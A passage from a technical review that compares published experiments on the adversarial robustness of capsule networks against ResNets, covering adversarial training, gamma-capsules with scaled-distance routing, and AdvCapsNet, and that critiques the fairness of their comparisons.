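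The two papers give different settings for the test attack. The attack paper gives 300 inner and 9 outer iterations, while the defence paper gives 9 inner and 300 outer. Both total 2,700 steps, but nine optimiser steps per round leave little time to find a good perturbation, and 300 rounds of adjusting $\alpha$ are far more than the search can use. Halving an interval of width 100 thirty times already makes it narrower than a millionth. The defence paper's order is therefore probably a mistake, but if it is correct, the defended models faced a weaker attack than the one in the original experiments. The defence paper also does not mention the original attack's mask, which confined perturbations to the object and its surroundings, so the norms in the two papers are harder to compare.

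### Adversarially trained CapsNets and ResNets

The main question for CapsNets is whether they still have an advantage over conventional convolutional networks when both are adversarially trained. In *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, Gu, Wu and Tresp used images from an eight-step PGD attack to train a ResNet-18 and a CapsNet built on the same convolutional layers. They then tested both against 40-step attacks, with the same L-infinity limits as in their tests without adversarial training. They also trained a second CapsNet with a loss that combined Vote-Attack with Caps-Attack, which targets the output capsules.

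| Dataset and training | ResNet: clean | ResNet: attacked | CapsNet: clean | CapsNet: Caps-Attack | CapsNet: Vote-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, normal | 92.2% | 0% | 92.8% | 17.3% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 79.5% | 43.9% | 75.0% | 45.5% | 43.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial with votes | – | – | 76.4% | 49.6% | 44.1% |
| SVHN, normal | 94.5% | 0.1% | 94.2% | 34.8% | 8.1% |
| SVHN, adversarial | 87.9% | 36.1% | 86.0% | 33.4% | 30.4% |
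| SVHN, adversarial with votes | – | – | 83.9% | 39.1% | 34.9% |

After adversarial training, the CapsNet had no advantage over the ResNet. On CIFAR-10, the two were equally robust under the stronger attack, but the CapsNet was 4.5 percentage points less accurate on clean images. On SVHN, the CapsNet was worse on both measures. Training with votes brought its robust accuracy on SVHN close to the ResNet's but lowered its clean accuracy further.

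Adversarial training also narrowed the gap between the two attacks on the CapsNet. On CIFAR-10, Vote-Attack lowered accuracy by 12.5 percentage points more than Caps-Attack before adversarial training, but by only 1.8 points more afterwards. Gradients from the output capsules thus became much more useful to the attacker, which suggests that adversarial training had removed most of the gradient obfuscation.

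On CIFAR-10, adding votes to the training widened the gap again, to 5.5 points. Accuracy rose by 4.1 points under Caps-Attack. It rose by only 0.5 points under the stronger Vote-Attack, about as much as it varies between runs. On SVHN, accuracy rose by 5.7 points under Caps-Attack and 4.5 under Vote-Attack, so more of the improvement seems real.

Gu, Wu and Tresp write that training with Vote-Attack alone does not work well. Vote-Attack bypasses the routing, so the network can adapt its routing to get around the perturbations without making the votes robust.

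Both networks used a small ResNet-18 backbone and were trained against a short attack. The figures compare two architectures trained in the same way and give little indication of how robust a CIFAR-10 classifier can become with a larger network or more training data.

### Gamma-capsules

Other researchers changed the routing as well as the training. Peer, Stabinger and Rodríguez-Sánchez, in *Increasing the adversarial robustness and explainability of capsule networks with γ-capsules*, wanted each capsule to represent a feature that remains useful under attack. For $N$ classes, they give the correct class a value $y_n$ of $N-1$ and every other class a value of −1. A feature $f$ marks the classes it suggests with 1 when it is present, and all its values are 0 when it is absent. The feature is robustly useful if, for some $\gamma>0$,

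$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\sum_n y_n f_n(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma .$$

In Fashion-MNIST, for example, one capsule responded to the body of a garment, which suggests five of the ten classes: T-shirt, pullover, dress, coat and shirt. If the image shows a pullover, the sum is 9 − 4 = 5. If an attack hides the feature, the sum falls to 0, and if it makes the feature appear in a picture of a shoe, the sum is −5. A feature that is easy to hide or fake therefore does not meet the condition.

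Peer and colleagues also wanted each capsule to send most of its output to a single parent. In dynamic routing, agreement is the scalar product of a vote and a parent capsule's output, so a very long vote can agree strongly with a nearly inactive parent. When the two point in the same direction, a vote of length 10 and an output of length 0.2 have an agreement of 2, while a vote of length 1 and an output of length 0.9 have an agreement of only 0.9.

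Their routing algorithm, scaled-distance agreement (SDA), limits the length of a vote to that of the capsule that produced it. It then bases agreement on distance:

$$b_{ij}=t_i\,\lVert\hat u_{j|i}-v_j\rVert,\qquad t_i<0 .$$

The score rises as the vote gets closer to the output. Distances cannot exceed 2, so without scaling ($t_i=-1$) a parent among ten candidates could get at most 45% of a capsule's output. Peer and colleagues choose $t_i$ so that a parent gets 90% when its distance is half that of the others.

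On MNIST, the coupling weights had a concentration of 0.02 with dynamic routing, 0.31 with EM routing and 0.48 with SDA, on a scale from 0 (equal weights) to 1 (all weight on a single parent). All three networks classified about 99% of clean images correctly after normal training.

For the robustness test, Peer and colleagues trained the SDA network on images from a 40-step PGD attack with an L-infinity limit of 0.3. The table shows accuracy under PGD with the same limit.

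| Routing | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | smallNORB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| EM | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| SDA, adversarially trained | 92.4% | 59.0% | 34.9% |

The paper describes adversarial training only for the SDA network, so the comparison does not show that SDA routing improves robustness. The same problem affects its FGSM results, in which SDA also did far better than the other two networks. A fair test would train all three networks on attacked images. The paper also does not give the adversarially trained SDA network's accuracy on clean images, so it is unknown whether the training reduced it.

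Peer and colleagues credit the capsule layers with some robustness beyond the training limit. At a limit of 0.5, their MNIST network still had an accuracy of 20.1%, while they report 0% for the adversarially trained CNNs of Mądry and colleagues at limits above 0.3. But with a limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every pixel of every image the same medium grey. The network must then give all the identical images the same label, which is correct for only about a tenth of the digits. Its true robust accuracy must therefore be lower than 20.1%. PGD must have missed successful perturbations, probably because 40 steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.4 from its starting value.

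The qualitative results are more informative. Peer and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a chosen output capsule became active. For most classes, the SDA network's images resembled the corresponding clothes. In the network with dynamic routing, a few scattered pixels were enough to produce an activation of 0.99. This suggests the SDA network had learned more recognisable features, though adversarial training could be the cause. The sneaker capsule was an exception, because it responded to arbitrary images and served as a "none of the above" class. An attacker could perhaps exploit such a capsule when any wrong label will do.

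### Sparse routing and AdvCapsNet

SDA's highly concentrated coupling weights fit a tentative finding by Zhao and Huang (2021) in *An Investigation on Sparsity of CapsNets for Adversarial Robustness*. They note that more routing passes make the connections between capsules sparser, and observed that sparser CapsNets are "possibly more robust". The Carlini-Wagner results in *RobCaps* suggest the opposite, since attacks on DeepCaps needed larger perturbations with one routing pass than with three. Sparse weights also produce small gradients, which may make a sparse network look more robust than it is.

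Li, Su and Zhu (2021) kept dynamic routing in AdvCapsNet but changed the training. They trained the network on pairs of clean and attacked images and added a penalty, the adversarial vector loss, to encourage it to use features that the attack leaves unchanged. They generated the attacked images by running FGSM on a ResNet-50, with a perturbation limit of 0.3.

In black-box tests on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a small set of photographs in ten classes, AdvCapsNet was harder to fool than an ordinary CapsNet and several CNNs. The attack images were generated with FGSM, PGD and a version of FGSM with momentum on five CNNs, including the ResNet-50 that had supplied the training images. The comparison networks had no adversarial training, so these tests can't separate the benefit of capsules from that of training on attacked images. Because the attack images came from other networks, the tests also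 don't show how AdvCapsNet would do against an attacker who used AdvCapsNet's gradients or targeted its votes.
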